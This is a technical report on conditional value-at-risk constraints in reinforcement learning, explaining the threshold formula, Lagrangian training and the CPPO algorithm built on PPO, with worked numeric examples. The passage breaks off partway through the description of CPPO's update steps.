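# Learned Value-at-Risk Thresholds in PPO with CVaR Constraints

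## Tail-cost constraints and clipped policy updates

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions that increase its total numerical reward. Standard methods maximize the average of that total, but an agent with an excellent average can still fail badly in one attempt out of twenty. For a walking robot or a car, that one attempt may matter more than the other nineteen. Some algorithms therefore limit the average cost of the agent's worst attempts, called its conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), and use a standard training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), for the rest of the learning. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduces one such algorithm, CPPO, which adds two learned numbers to PPO: a threshold that marks where the bad attempts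 begin, and a weight on the penalty for them. CVaR comes from finance, and PPO from earlier work on simulated robots and video games.

### The decision process and its limit on cost

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$; the environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. One run from start to finish is an episode $\xi$. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards,

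$$D(\xi) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Actions and transitions are both random, so the return is a random variable, and ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes its expectation $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[D]$.

A constrained Markov decision process assigns each step a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward. The cost might be for a collision or for drifting out of a lane. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) credits the formalism to Altman's 1999 work. The episode cost is $C = \sum_t \gamma^t c_t$, and the standard problem is to maximize $J(\theta)$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$. With a constraint, a designer only has to decide how much cost is tolerable. Including collisions in the reward would instead require guessing how many units of progress a collision is worth.

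A policy can satisfy a constraint on expected cost and still fail badly in some episodes. As Sootla and colleagues remark, a car that stays in its lane "on average" can still cause a catastrophe. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) criticize constrained reinforcement learning in general for the same reason in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*.

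### Two policies with the same average cost

Suppose a steady policy has an episode cost of 8 in half of its episodes and 12 in the other half, while an erratic policy has a cost of 5 in 95% of episodes and 105 in the remaining 5%. Both average 10, so any limit on expected cost either accepts both or rejects both.

The obvious repair is to look at a quantile. The value-at-risk (VaR) at confidence level $\alpha$ is the smallest value that the cost stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$:

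$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{c : P(C \le c) \ge \alpha\}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.9$ the steady policy has a VaR of 12 and the erratic policy a VaR of 5. The erratic policy wrongly appears safer because its disasters occupy only the last 5% of the distribution, beyond the 90% quantile. Raising the disaster cost from 105 to 10,005 would leave its VaR at 5. In *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) list this insensitivity to extreme losses as VaR's central property. They consider it an advantage in some settings because it also keeps badly estimated tails from affecting VaR.

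CVaR is the average cost of the worst $1-\alpha$ of episodes. For the steady policy it is 12. For the erratic policy the worst tenth consists of the 5% of episodes that cost 105 and another 5% that cost 5, so the CVaR is 55. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, defined it for losses with a continuous distribution, where it equals the mean of all losses at or above the VaR. That shortcut breaks when many episodes share the same cost. Applied to the erratic policy it averages everything at or above 5, which is every episode, and returns the plain mean of 10. The general definition that Sarykalin and colleagues give splits the tied episodes:

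$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = w\,\text{VaR}_\alpha(C) + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[C \mid C > \text{VaR}_\alpha(C)], \qquad w = \frac{P(C \le \text{VaR}_\alpha(C)) - \alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $w = (0.95-0.9)/0.1 = 0.5$, which gives $0.5 \cdot 5 + 0.5 \cdot 105 = 55$ again. If the VaR is the largest possible cost, CVaR equals VaR. Ying and colleagues define CVaR by the shortcut. This does little harm for the smoothly varying returns of a simulated robot, but it would matter for a cost that counts collisions.

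In a finite batch of episodes, the tail can include a fraction of an episode. Sarykalin and colleagues give an example with six equally likely losses and $\alpha = 7/12$. The tail holds two and a half of them, so the two largest get weight 2/5 each and the third largest gets 1/5. A training batch is also a list of equally weighted losses, usually a short one. Ten episodes from the erratic policy contain no disaster about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), and the measured CVaR is then 5. A CVaR constraint targets the right quantity, but an algorithm that enforces it from samples can react only to disasters in those samples.

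CVaR is never smaller than VaR. If $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$, it follows that an episode costs more than $d$ with probability at most $1-\alpha$. As $\alpha$ falls towards 0, CVaR approaches the mean; as $\alpha$ rises towards 1, it approaches the worst possible cost. The tail-constrained problem is

$$\max_\theta J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $d = 20$, the steady policy passes and the erratic one fails. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) treats an early version of this problem, and Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues develop it at length in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015). They use a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev that expresses CVaR as an ordinary expectation minimized over one extra number, the threshold $\eta$.

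### Learning from sampled episodes

To improve a policy, an algorithm needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises the expected return fastest. The difficulty is that $\theta$ affects $J$ only through the probabilities of the episodes. The score-function identity, $\nabla P_\theta(\xi) = P_\theta(\xi)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\xi)$, gets around it:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[D(\xi)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\xi)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[D(\xi)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

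The second step holds because the environment's transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out of the gradient. An algorithm can therefore estimate the expression from sampled episodes without a model of the environment. The argument also holds if the return $D$ is replaced by any other fixed function of the episode, including a penalty on its cost.

The raw estimate is noisy because it credits every action in an episode with the entire return. Practical methods replace $D$ with an estimate $\hat A_t$ of the advantage, which is how much better the action $a_t$ turned out than the policy's average behaviour from state $s_t$. A simple version sums the rewards observed after step $t$, adds a learned estimate of the rewards that would follow the last observed state, and subtracts the learned value of $s_t$. The policy update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely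 and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Episodes cost computing time, which makes several gradient steps on one batch attractive. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that with the plain policy-gradient objective this often produces destructively large updates. After the first step the data no longer come from the current policy, so PPO reweights each action by the probability ratio

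$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{p_\text{new}}{p_\text{old}},$$

where $p_\text{new}$ is the probability that the current policy gives to the action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $p_\text{old}$ is the probability that the policy which collected the batch gave to it. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as $\theta$ changes. Maximizing $\rho_t \hat A_t$ alone would reward unlimited drift. PPO maximizes the clipped surrogate instead:

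$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function holds the ratio within the band from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ is a common choice.

To see when the gradient vanishes, suppose the old policy gave an action probability 0.25 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The clipping band then covers probabilities from 0.20 to 0.30.

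| Advantage | New probability | Ratio $\rho$ | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Surrogate (the smaller) | Slope in $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.275 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| +2 | 0.350 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| +2 | 0.175 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2 |
| −2 | 0.175 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.350 | 1.4 | −2.8 | −2.4 | −2.8 | −2 |

The slope is zero only where the ratio has left the band in the direction the advantage favours, meaning that a good action is already much more likely or a bad one already much less likely. Where the policy has moved the wrong way, as in the third and fifth rows, the full gradient remains and pushes the probability back. Every ratio equals 1 at the first step on a batch, so clipping protects the policy only if the algorithm takes more than one step per batch.

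Schulman and colleagues compared surrogate objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. Clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, while widths of 0.1 and 0.3 averaged 0.76 and 0.70. The unclipped surrogate averaged −0.39, mostly because it did far worse than the untrained policy on one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah. The best alternative to clipping, a penalty on the distance between the old and new policies, averaged 0.74. The evidence against leaving the ratio unconstrained is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular clipping width.

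Clipping alone does not make a policy update safe. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, it limits the surrogate's incentive to move the probability ratio outside the clipping band, but does not bound the ratio itself. All actions share the parameters $\theta$, so gradients from other samples can still push a ratio far outside the band. The surrogate also contains only reward advantages, so costs must be handled separately.

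### A price on violation

They enter through a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_\theta\; -J(\theta) + \lambda\big(\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) - d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty, in units of return, on each unit of tail cost above the limit $d$. Suppose the steady policy earns an average return of 100, the erratic one earns 110, and $d = 20$. Their penalized returns are then $100 + 8\lambda$ and $110 - 35\lambda$, so the erratic policy has the higher penalized return until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.23, above which the steady one does.

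Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm learns it. For any fixed policy, as Sootla and colleagues note, the maximizing $\lambda$ is zero if the policy meets the constraint and infinite if it does not. Practical algorithms move towards these extremes in small steps. The update in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) is typical:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \ell_\lambda\,(\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha(C) - d)\big),$$

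where $\ell_\lambda$ is a step size and the hat marks a measurement over recent episodes. With a step size of 0.01, a measured CVaR of 55 raises the price by 0.35, and one of 12 lowers it by 0.08. That algorithm also has a learned model of future costs, but it takes the measurement from realized episodes so that errors in the model do not distort the price.

In the two-policy example, $\lambda$ never settles. When it is above 0.23, the agent prefers the steady policy, the constraint is slack, and $\lambda$ falls. When it is below 0.23, the agent prefers the erratic policy and $\lambda$ rises again. Real policies vary continuously, so training can find a compromise, but it isn't guaranteed to. If no policy can meet the limit, $\lambda$ grows without bound. Chow and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that some policy satisfies the constraint strictly, while Zeng and Dixit (2025) cap $\lambda$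 in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*.

Researchers disagree about how closely the relaxed problem is related to the original one. Chow and colleagues use a saddle-point theorem to show that a local saddle point of the relaxed problem, where neither a small change to the policy and threshold nor a change to the Lagrange multiplier gives an improvement, yields a locally optimal policy for the constrained problem. Lee and colleagues write that this line of work has established no meaningful relation between the two problems. Their own relaxation is exact under an extra condition, but it constrains the reward at single steps rather than the total over an episode. The local result is useful, but it does not bound how far the resulting policy is from the best policy that respects the limit.

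### Symbols

From here on, $C$ is the episode cost, $\alpha$ is the fraction of episodes outside the tail, $\eta$ is the threshold, $d$ is the largest CVaR allowed, and $\lambda$ is the multiplier. For papers that constrain the return $D$, $C = -D$. Papers use different symbols for almost all of these quantities, so each cell in the table below gives the expression in the source's notation that equals the column's symbol.

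| Source | Quantity at risk | $\alpha$ | $\eta$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | portfolio loss | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | none (they minimize CVaR) |
| Chow and colleagues | episode cost | $\alpha$ | $\nu$ | $\beta$ |
| Ying and colleagues | return | $\alpha$ | $-\eta$ | $-\beta$ |
| Zeng and Dixit | return | $1-\alpha$ | $-\eta$ | $-\beta$ |
| Lee and colleagues | reward at one step | $1-\beta$ | $-t$ | $-(1-\gamma)c$ |

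Even with the table, some of the notation can be confusing. Chow and colleagues at one point describe CVaR as the average of the worst "α-fraction" of losses, but their formula averages the worst $1-\alpha$. In their chance-constrained problem, which limits the probability of a high cost, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ swap roles. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses $\varepsilon$ for the tail fraction, the same symbol PPO uses for the clipping width.

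When Zeng and Dixit train at $\alpha = 0.25$, they constrain the worst quarter of returns, which is a confidence level of 0.75 in this report's notation. In Ying and colleagues' form, requiring the worst episodes to return at least 500 on average means setting $\beta = 500$, which becomes $d = -500$ here. The limit is negative because an episode's cost is its negated return, so a return of 600 is a cost of $-600$, which is below the limit.

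## How a threshold turns CVaR into an ordinary expectation

The score-function identity works for the expected value of any fixed function of an episode, but CVaR does not have that form. Which episodes count as the worst depends on the policy, so a change in $\theta$ alters both the probabilities and the set that the average runs over. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed the difficulty with a function of one extra number, the threshold $\eta$:

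$$G(\eta) = \eta + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big]}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\, G(\eta).$$

The hinge penalty $(C-\eta)^+$ is the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the threshold, or zero if the cost is below it. For a given $\eta$, $G(\eta)$ is the expectation of a fixed function of the episode, so an algorithm can estimate it and its gradient from samples without knowing which episodes belong to the tail.

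Suppose a policy produces ten equally likely episode costs: 0, 0, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 40 and 90. At $\alpha = 0.8$ the tail is the two highest costs, so the CVaR is $(40+90)/2 = 65$. Here $G(\eta)$ is $\eta$ plus half the total excess over $\eta$, because $10 \times (1-\alpha) = 2$. With the threshold at 25, the excesses are 15 and 65, so $G(25) = 25 + 80/2 = 65$, which equals the CVaR.

| Threshold $\eta$ | Episodes above it | Total excess | $G(\eta)$ | Slope just above $\eta$ |
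|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10 | 315 | 147.5 | −4 |
| 0 | 8 | 215 | 107.5 | −3 |
| 10 | 5 | 140 | 80 | −1.5 |
| 25 | 2 | 80 | 65 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 50 | 65 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 1 | 30 | 75 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

### Why the minimum lies at the quantile

Raise the threshold by a small amount $\delta$. The first term of $G$ grows by $\delta$. The hinge shrinks by $\delta$ in every episode that costs more than $\eta$, and such episodes have probability $1 - F(\eta)$, where $F(\eta) = P(C \le \eta)$ is the cumulative distribution function of the cost. The slope is therefore

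$$G'(\eta) = 1 - \frac{1-F(\eta)}{1-\alpha} = \frac{F(\eta)-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The slope of $G$ is negative while fewer than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes lie at or below the threshold, and positive once more than that do. The slope never decreases because $F$ never decreases, so $G$ is convex and any local minimum is also a global minimum. The slope is $-\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ far to the left and 1 far to the right, so $G$ rises in both directions and must reach its minimum in between. Lee and colleagues use this to restrict the search to a bounded interval that contains the smallest and largest possible values.

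If $F$ is continuous, as the original proof assumed, the minimum is where $F(\eta) = \alpha$. Discrete costs make $F$ jump, and it may jump straight past $\alpha$. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, cover that case by taking the slopes on the two sides of $\eta$ separately. The right-hand slope contains $P(C \le \eta)$ and the left-hand slope $P(C < \eta)$. A minimizer needs a left slope of at most zero and a right slope of at least zero, which means

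$$P(C < \eta) \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; P(C \le \eta).$$

The numbers that satisfy this are the $\alpha$-quantiles of the cost, and the smallest of them is the VaR. In the ten-episode example, $F$ equals 0.8 from 25 up to 40, so $G$ is flat at 65 there, and the VaR is the left end, 25. For the erratic policy, whose cost is 5 in 95% of episodes and 105 in the rest, the slope of $G$ at $\alpha = 0.9$ jumps from −9 to 0.5 at a cost of 5, so 5 is the only minimizer.

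It remains to check that the minimum value is the CVaR. Write $v$ for the VaR and split the expected excess into the probability of exceeding $v$ and the average excess when that happens:

$$G(v) = v + \frac{P(C>v)}{1-\alpha}\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid C>v] - v\big).$$

The fraction in front of the bracket is $1-w$, where $w$ is the weight from the general definition of CVaR. Substituting it gives $G(v) = w\,v + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[C \mid C > v]$, which is that definition. If no cost exceeds $v$, the expected excess is zero and $G(v) = v$, which is also correct. The formula therefore splits tied episodes correctly without a special case. For the erratic policy, $G(5) = 5 + 0.05 \cdot 100/0.1 = 55$, the same value as the earlier weighted average. Howlett and Piantadosi (2007) later published another direct proof of the theorem in *A note on conditional value at risk (CVaR)*.

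The minimum value of a function is usually much better behaved than the point where the minimum occurs, which Rockafellar and Uryasev consider the fundamental reason CVaR is easier to optimize than VaR. In the ten episodes, as $\alpha$ goes from 0.79 to 0.81, the VaR jumps from 25 to 40, while the CVaR moves only from 63.1 to 66.3. The target for a learned $\eta$ can therefore jump even when the risk has barely changed.

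### Dropping the minimum from the constraint

Written out with the formula, the tail-constrained problem still has an optimization inside its constraint:

$$\max_\theta J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_\eta G(\theta,\eta) \le d,$$

where $G(\theta,\eta)$ is the function above for the costs of policy $\pi_\theta$. The practical methods solve a simpler problem, in which the threshold is just one more variable:

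$$\max_{\theta,\,\eta} J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\theta,\eta) \le d.$$

The two problems have the same optimal policies. If a policy satisfies the first constraint, setting $\eta$ to the policy's VaR minimizes $G(\theta,\eta)$ over $\eta$, so $G(\theta,\eta) = \text{CVaR} \le d$ and the pair $(\theta,\eta)$ satisfies the second constraint with the same return. Conversely, if a pair $(\theta,\eta)$ satisfies the second constraint, then $\text{CVaR} \le G(\theta,\eta) \le d$ because CVaR is the minimum of $G$ over all thresholds, so the policy satisfies the first constraint.

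Rockafellar and Uryasev prove this for any number of CVaR constraints at once, each with its own confidence level and threshold. Lee and colleagues give the same two-step argument for their single-step constraints. Sootla and colleagues state the joint problem for episode costs, and Ying and colleagues use it to derive CPPO.

The threshold that solves the joint problem is not always a quantile. With $d = 70$ in the ten-episode example, every $\eta$ from 17.5 to 50 satisfies $G(\eta) \le 70$, and all of them are equally good solutions because $\eta$ does not appear in the objective. The threshold has to lie between 25 and 40 only when the policy's CVaR equals $d$, which happens here at $d = 65$. The learned threshold can therefore be expected to settle at the VaR only while the constraint binds. The same is true in the Lagrangian, where $\lambda$ multiplies the slope in $\eta$, so nothing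 moves the threshold when $\lambda = 0$.

In a portfolio problem, $G$ is often jointly convex in the decision and the threshold, which rules out bad local solutions. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that this depends on the decision not affecting the distribution of the random outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the policy does affect the distribution of episodes, so $G$ is generally not jointly convex in $\theta$ and $\eta$, although it remains convex in $\eta$ for each fixed policy. The lemma therefore guarantees that the two problems have the same solutions, but it does not make those solutions easier to find.

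### How far a wrong threshold overstates the risk

During training the threshold will usually be somewhat wrong. CVaR is the minimum of $G$ over all thresholds, so if the expectation is computed exactly, a wrong threshold can overstate the CVaR but never understate it.

In the ten-episode example, $G$ overstates the CVaR of 65 at both $\eta = 10$ and $\eta = 60$. With $\eta = 10$, the worst two episodes have excesses of 30 and 80, and half their sum plus 10 gives the correct 65. But the episodes that cost 15, 20 and 25 also exceed the threshold, and half the sum of their excesses of 5, 10 and 15 adds 15 to $G$. With $\eta = 60$, the episode that costs 40 belongs to the tail and is 20 below the threshold, which should lower the tail average. The hinge counts this difference as zero, which adds 10 to $G$.

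Adding up the slope from a quantile $q$ to the threshold gives the exact error:

$$G(\eta) - \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \int_q^{\eta} \frac{F(u)-\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,du.$$

From 40 to 60 the slope is 0.5, which gives the error of 10. The integral is also positive when $\eta$ lies below $q$, since then both the slope and the direction of integration are negative. If the cost has a density $f$ near the quantile, $F(u) - \alpha$ is approximately $f(q)(u-q)$, and so

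$$G(\eta) - \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \approx \frac{f(q)}{2(1-\alpha)}\,(\eta-q)^2.$$

Small errors in the threshold therefore matter very little. For a normally distributed cost at $\alpha = 0.9$, an error of 0.1 standard deviations overstates the CVaR by less than 0.01 standard deviations. An error of 0.5 standard deviations overstates it by 0.18 if the threshold is too high and 0.27 if it is too low. This asymmetry grows with the confidence level, because the slope is 1 when the threshold is far above the costs but $-\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ when it is far below them, which is −19 at $\alpha = 0.95$.

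The error is on the safe side, but it can reduce reward. With $d = 70$, the example policy meets its limit, but a threshold of 10 gives $G = 80$, an apparent violation of 10. An algorithm that updates its multiplier with $G$ would then raise $\lambda$ when it should lower it, and the agent would give up reward unnecessarily.

### What the policy learns from the hinge

The threshold also determines which episodes the policy update penalizes. Applying the score-function identity to the Lagrangian gives, in the notation used here, the gradient that Ying and colleagues derive:

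$$\nabla_\theta\big[J(\theta) - \lambda\, G(\theta,\eta)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(D(\xi) - \frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,(C(\xi)-\eta)^+\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\xi)\Big].$$

Each episode's return falls by $\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ times the excess of its cost over the threshold. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, that factor is 0.5. If the threshold is 25, the return falls by 32.5 for the episode with a cost of 90 and by 7.5 for the one with a cost of 40. The other eight returns don't change.

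When the threshold $\eta$ is the only minimizer of $G$, this penalty gives the true gradient of CVaR. The quantile shifts as the policy changes, but the slope of $G$ in $\eta$ is zero at the minimizer, so the shift has no first-order effect. An algorithm can therefore treat $\eta$ as a constant during the policy step.

A threshold above all the costs makes the hinge zero in every episode. At $\eta = 100$ the constraint value is 100, which appears to violate any lower limit, but the hinge gives the policy no training signal about cost. Raising $\lambda$ does not help, because it multiplies zero. Until the threshold falls below the highest cost, the agent only maximizes reward.

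If instead the threshold lies below all the costs, the hinge is $C - \eta$. The constant $-\eta$ doesn't affect the expected gradient because the probabilities of all episodes always sum to 1. The remaining penalty, $\lambda C/(1-\alpha)$, is that of an ordinary expected-cost constraint with its multiplier scaled up, here by a factor of 5. The agent is then trained to reduce its average cost, with no extra weight on the tail. Between these extremes the change is gradual. The worst two episodes account for all of the penalty at $\eta = 25$, 79% of it at $\eta = 10$, and 60% at $\eta = 0$.

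For example, the steady and erratic policies both have an average cost of 10, and their costs never fall below 5. At $\eta = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, $G$ therefore equals $5 + (10-5)/0.1 = 55$ for both, although the steady policy's CVaR is only 12. With the same average returns and limit as before, the penalized returns are $110 - 35\lambda$ for the erratic policy and $100 - 35\lambda$ for the steady one, so the erratic policy scores higher at every $\lambda$. At $\eta = 12$, the steady policy would score higher once $\lambda$ exceeded about 0.22.

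In this example, 5 is the correct threshold for the erratic policy. An algorithm that alternates between finding the best threshold for the current policy and the best policy for the current threshold would therefore get stuck there, with the constraint violated and $\lambda$ growing. Mixing in the steady policy lowers the CVaR only once the agent uses it in more than one episode in nineteen, when the 90% quantile rises above 5. This problem comes from the lack of joint convexity, and tracking the quantile accurately does not fix it.

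Even a small threshold error affects the policy signal more than it affects the constraint value. Differentiating the slope of $G$ with respect to $\theta$ shows that the error in the gradient of $G$ is approximately

$$\frac{\eta-q}{1-\alpha}\,\nabla_\theta F_\theta(q),$$

which is linear in $\eta - q$. Halving the threshold error divides the error in the constraint value by four but the error in the gradient only by two. A reported CVaR that is almost exactly right is therefore weak evidence that the policy update is right as well.

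On a flat stretch, the gradient can depend on the threshold even though $G$ does not. In the ten-episode example, an episode that costs 40 gets a penalty at $\eta = 25$ and none at $\eta = 40$. Both are defensible because CVaR has a kink at this point, and each end of the flat stretch gives the slope on one side of it. If episodes that cost 40 become slightly more common and replace low-cost ones, the worst fifth still averages 65, so the zero penalty at $\eta = 40$ is correct. If they become slightly rarer, an episode that costs 25 enters the tail and the CVaR falls, and the penalty at $\eta = 25$ measures that fall.

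Even with a perfect threshold, $G$ is an ordinary expectation but not one of a sum of step costs, because the hinge applies to the episode's total. The same collision may therefore add nothing to the penalty in a low-cost episode and its full cost in a high-cost one. The agent cannot tell these situations apart unless the state includes something like the cost so far. Sootla and colleagues describe earlier work that added such a variable for the CVaR constraint. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the hinge to the reward at each step, which lets them use PPO unchanged on a transformed reward but constrains a different quantity.

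### When a finite batch breaks the guarantee

Everything so far used exact expectations. In training, an algorithm replaces the expectation with an average over $N$ sampled episodes:

$$\hat G(\eta) = \eta + \frac{1}{N(1-\alpha)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(C_i-\eta)^+.$$

If the threshold was fixed before the batch was collected, $\hat G(\eta)$ is correct on average, so its average is still at least the CVaR. The estimate from a single batch can fall below the CVaR if the batch misses the rare disasters, as batches from the erratic policy often do. If the ten costs are the true distribution and the agent samples ten new episodes from it, the cost of 90 is absent about 35% of the time. With the threshold at 60, $\hat G$ is then 60, which is below the true CVaR of 65, even though the exact value at that threshold is 75.

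Choosing the threshold on the same batch biases the estimate downward, which is the dangerous direction. The batch minimum can't exceed $\hat G$ at the true quantile, which averages to the CVaR, so the batch minimum averages to the CVaR or less. In a batch without the 90, the minimum is at most 40.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's original experiments give an example of the size of this effect. They built portfolios from three investments with normally distributed returns, for which the minimum CVaR has an exact formula, and compared that value with the minimum they found on samples. At $\alpha = 0.99$ with 1,000 random samples, the estimate was 5.1% too low. With evenly spread "quasi-random" samples it was 8.2% too low, and all fifteen quasi-random estimates, across three confidence levels and five sample sizes, fell below the true value. By 20,000 samples the shortfall at $\alpha = 0.99$ was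 0.6%. They optimized the portfolio on the same sample as the threshold, so the threshold accounts for only part of the shortfall. Still, 1,000 samples at $\alpha = 0.99$ leave ten in the tail, which is more than many reinforcement learning batches would provide.

Rare, very large costs make the estimates worse. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proposes an estimator for such heavy-tailed losses that truncates extreme values, averages the sample in groups and takes the median of the group averages. It applies these steps to the formula containing $\eta$, so a few extreme or corrupted samples have less influence on both the decision and the threshold. Its guarantees apply to choosing a decision from a given sample of losses, but in reinforcement learning each policy update changes the distribution of the next sample. A threshold learned from earlier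 batches then reflects a policy the agent no longer uses.

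## The CPPO training loop and its moving limit

With the threshold as an extra variable, the constrained problem has three unknowns: the policy parameters $\theta$, the threshold $\eta$ and the multiplier $\lambda$. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) trains them in a loop that collects a batch of episodes, takes a small gradient step on each unknown, and repeats. CPPO keeps this loop but replaces the plain policy gradient with PPO and lets the constraint's limit change during training.

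### The three gradients

Chow and Ghavamzadeh minimize the expected episode cost subject to a limit on the CVaR of the same cost. Their Lagrangian is

$$L(\theta,\eta,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[C] + \lambda\big(G(\theta,\eta) - d\big),$$

and training descends in $\theta$ and $\eta$ while it ascends in $\lambda$. The gradients are

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(C + \frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}(C-\eta)^+\Big)\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\xi)\Big],$$

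$$\partial_\eta L = \lambda\Big(1 - \frac{P(C \ge \eta)}{1-\alpha}\Big), \qquad \partial_\lambda L = G(\theta,\eta) - d.$$

The policy gradient is the same penalized gradient as before, with expected cost in place of the return. The threshold gradient is $\lambda$ times the slope of $G$.

The algorithm runs $N$ episodes, replaces each expectation with a batch average and takes one step in each variable. It confines $\eta$ to the range of possible discounted costs and $\lambda$ to the interval from 0 to a cap $\lambda_{\max}$. If $\lambda$ settles at the cap, the algorithm doubles the cap and continues. Doubling the cap relies on the limit $d$ never changing and on some policy being able to meet it. If a finite value of $\lambda$ is enough to enforce the limit, a few doublings will raise the cap to that value.

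The paper also has a version that learns after every step instead of every episode, which requires writing the hinge penalty as a sum of step costs. To do this, Chow and Ghavamzadeh add a running budget $s$ to the state. It starts at $\eta$, and after each step with cost $c$ it becomes $(s-c)/\gamma$. If the budget is negative when the episode ends, the agent pays a final cost of $\lambda(-s)^+/(1-\alpha)$, which after discounting equals the hinge penalty. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\eta = 25$, step costs of 10 and 20 leave a budget of $-5$, an excess of 5. The budget also gives the policy a record of past cost, which the ordinary state usually lacks, but CPPO does not include it.

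### One iteration of CPPO

Ying and colleagues write the problem in terms of the return:

$$\max_\theta J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\text{CVaR}_\alpha(-D) \ge \beta.$$

The left side of the constraint is the average return of the worst fraction $1-\alpha$ of episodes. The constraint uses the same return $D$ that the agent maximizes, so CPPO has no separate safety cost. In their 2015 paper, Chow and colleagues instead give each step two costs, one to minimize on average and one whose tail they limit.

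CPPO penalizes low returns, which is a problem if "safe" means avoiding something specific, such as collisions. For example, a delivery robot might earn 1 point per metre and lose 50 for a collision. An episode with 900 metres and one collision returns 850, while a careful episode of 600 metres returns 600. The careful episode is the one in the lower tail, so CPPO penalizes it instead of the collision. To make CPPO penalize collisions, the designer has to guess how large the collision penalty in the reward should be, and constraints were meant to avoid that guesswork.

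Ying and colleagues write that the earlier CVaR papers ignore the reward and therefore cannot be used directly in reinforcement learning. This seems too strong, because a negated reward is a cost and they run Chow and Ghavamzadeh's algorithm as one of their baselines. CPPO differs from the earlier work mainly in using PPO and a moving limit.

In the formulas below, $\tilde\eta = -\eta$ is the threshold on the return scale, $\beta = -d$, and each $\ell$ is a learning rate. Each iteration starts by running the current policy for $N$ episodes. For each episode $\xi_i$, the algorithm computes the total return $D_i$, the reward still to come after each step, and the advantage estimates. Then it makes five updates.

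The threshold moves first. In return form and in cost form, the update is

$$\tilde\eta \leftarrow \tilde\eta + \ell_\eta \lambda\Big(1 - \frac{\#\{i : D_i \le \tilde\eta\}}{N(1-\alpha)}\Big), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta - \ell_\eta \lambda\Big(1 - \frac{\#\{i : C_i \ge \eta\}}{N(1-\alpha)}\Big),$$

where $\#$ counts episodes. If too many episodes cost at least $\eta$, the cost threshold rises, and if too few do, it falls. Only the count matters, so an episode that costs 1,000 moves the threshold no further than one that costs 41.

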